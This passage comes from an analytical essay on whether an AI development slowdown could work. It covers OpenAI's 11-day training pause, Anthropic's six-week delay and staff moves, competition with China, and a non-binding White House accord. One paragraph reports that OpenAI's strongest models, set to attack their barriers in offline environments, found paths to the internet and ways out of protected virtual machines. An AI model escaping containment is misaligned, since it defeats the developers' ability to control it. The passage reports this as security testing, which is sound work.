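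This is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a slowdown of a few years, which requires rivals to trust each other for much less time. A slowdown is also easier to verify because factories are hard to hide. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them, but secretly doubling a country's electricity supply would be far harder. Training an AI model is easier to conceal than an industrial boom, although the largest training runs still need enormous data centres.

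Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that he expects competition between the United States and China to override normal concern for safety. In his scenario's happier ending, developers stop on their own at the last minute to solve the problem of AI's goals. He calls this a "terrifying path" and does not recommend aiming for it. One reason to agree is that a developer that stops alone can wait only as long as its lead lasts, unless it is willing to fall behind.

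*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's November essay, reports him as writing that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to 12 months. In September he had asked for "an extra year or two". By his figures, American companies could not delay by that much without letting Chinese ones catch up, unless China slowed down too or the lead grew.

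### How people responded to the warnings of 2026

The events of 2026 offer some evidence of how people respond to a warning. OpenAI's September pause in training its most capable models lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved this work into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models found new paths to the internet and ways to escape from protected virtual machines. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws, and it resumed training on 1 October.

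So a short pause can achieve a lot when engineers have a specific fault to fix. In the model's terms, *s* was very high for those 11 days. But OpenAI was making it harder for AI models to escape, which is much easier than ensuring they don't try to.

Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, but on 5 November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers who were improving the models' abilities have moved to safety, security and related work, and that more than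 100 other employees are following. Smaller experiments continue.

The staff transfers may matter more than the six weeks. If *s* is 5%, a six-week delay lowers the chance of failure by less than one percentage point. If the extra staff across the industry doubled *s* to 10%, the chance of failure after two years would fall from 90% to 82%. There is no evidence yet that the extra staff will have that large an effect.

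In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's strategy of trying to set an example of good practice while competing at the frontier. He thinks this encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence too. Google did not wait, releasing four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November by Freedom Bunker's count.

Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait would be a deliberate bottleneck. Over five generations of models, it could add 10 to 15 months, close to the lower end of what he asked for in September. The real delay would be shorter, because companies could keep using older models for research during each wait.

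OpenAI's leaders replied within hours with their own proposal. The Chinese version of the same report, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, says they want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and to raise that limit as safety methods improve. They didn't say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. A joint slowdown may also be illegal, since competitors who agree to one could look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal.

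Legislation could remove that obstacle, but the White House has not asked for any. Basu (2026) sums up the president's terms to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September commits them to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, but it does not address the pace of development. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge.

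The administration has done a little more since then. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies under existing law. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new government task force was given 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in early February 2027. On 3 December officials met the accord's signers and agreed on dates, which The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives as the end of December for hiring auditors and the end of January for minimum internal standards.

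These measures show that a visible warning can lead companies to pause for days or weeks while the government lets them set the pace of development. Governments might react differently to a disaster, since nobody had died in the incidents that prompted these measures. But a critic who expects ten years of slow industrial growth to make people safer is counting on a much stronger response than these incidents produced.
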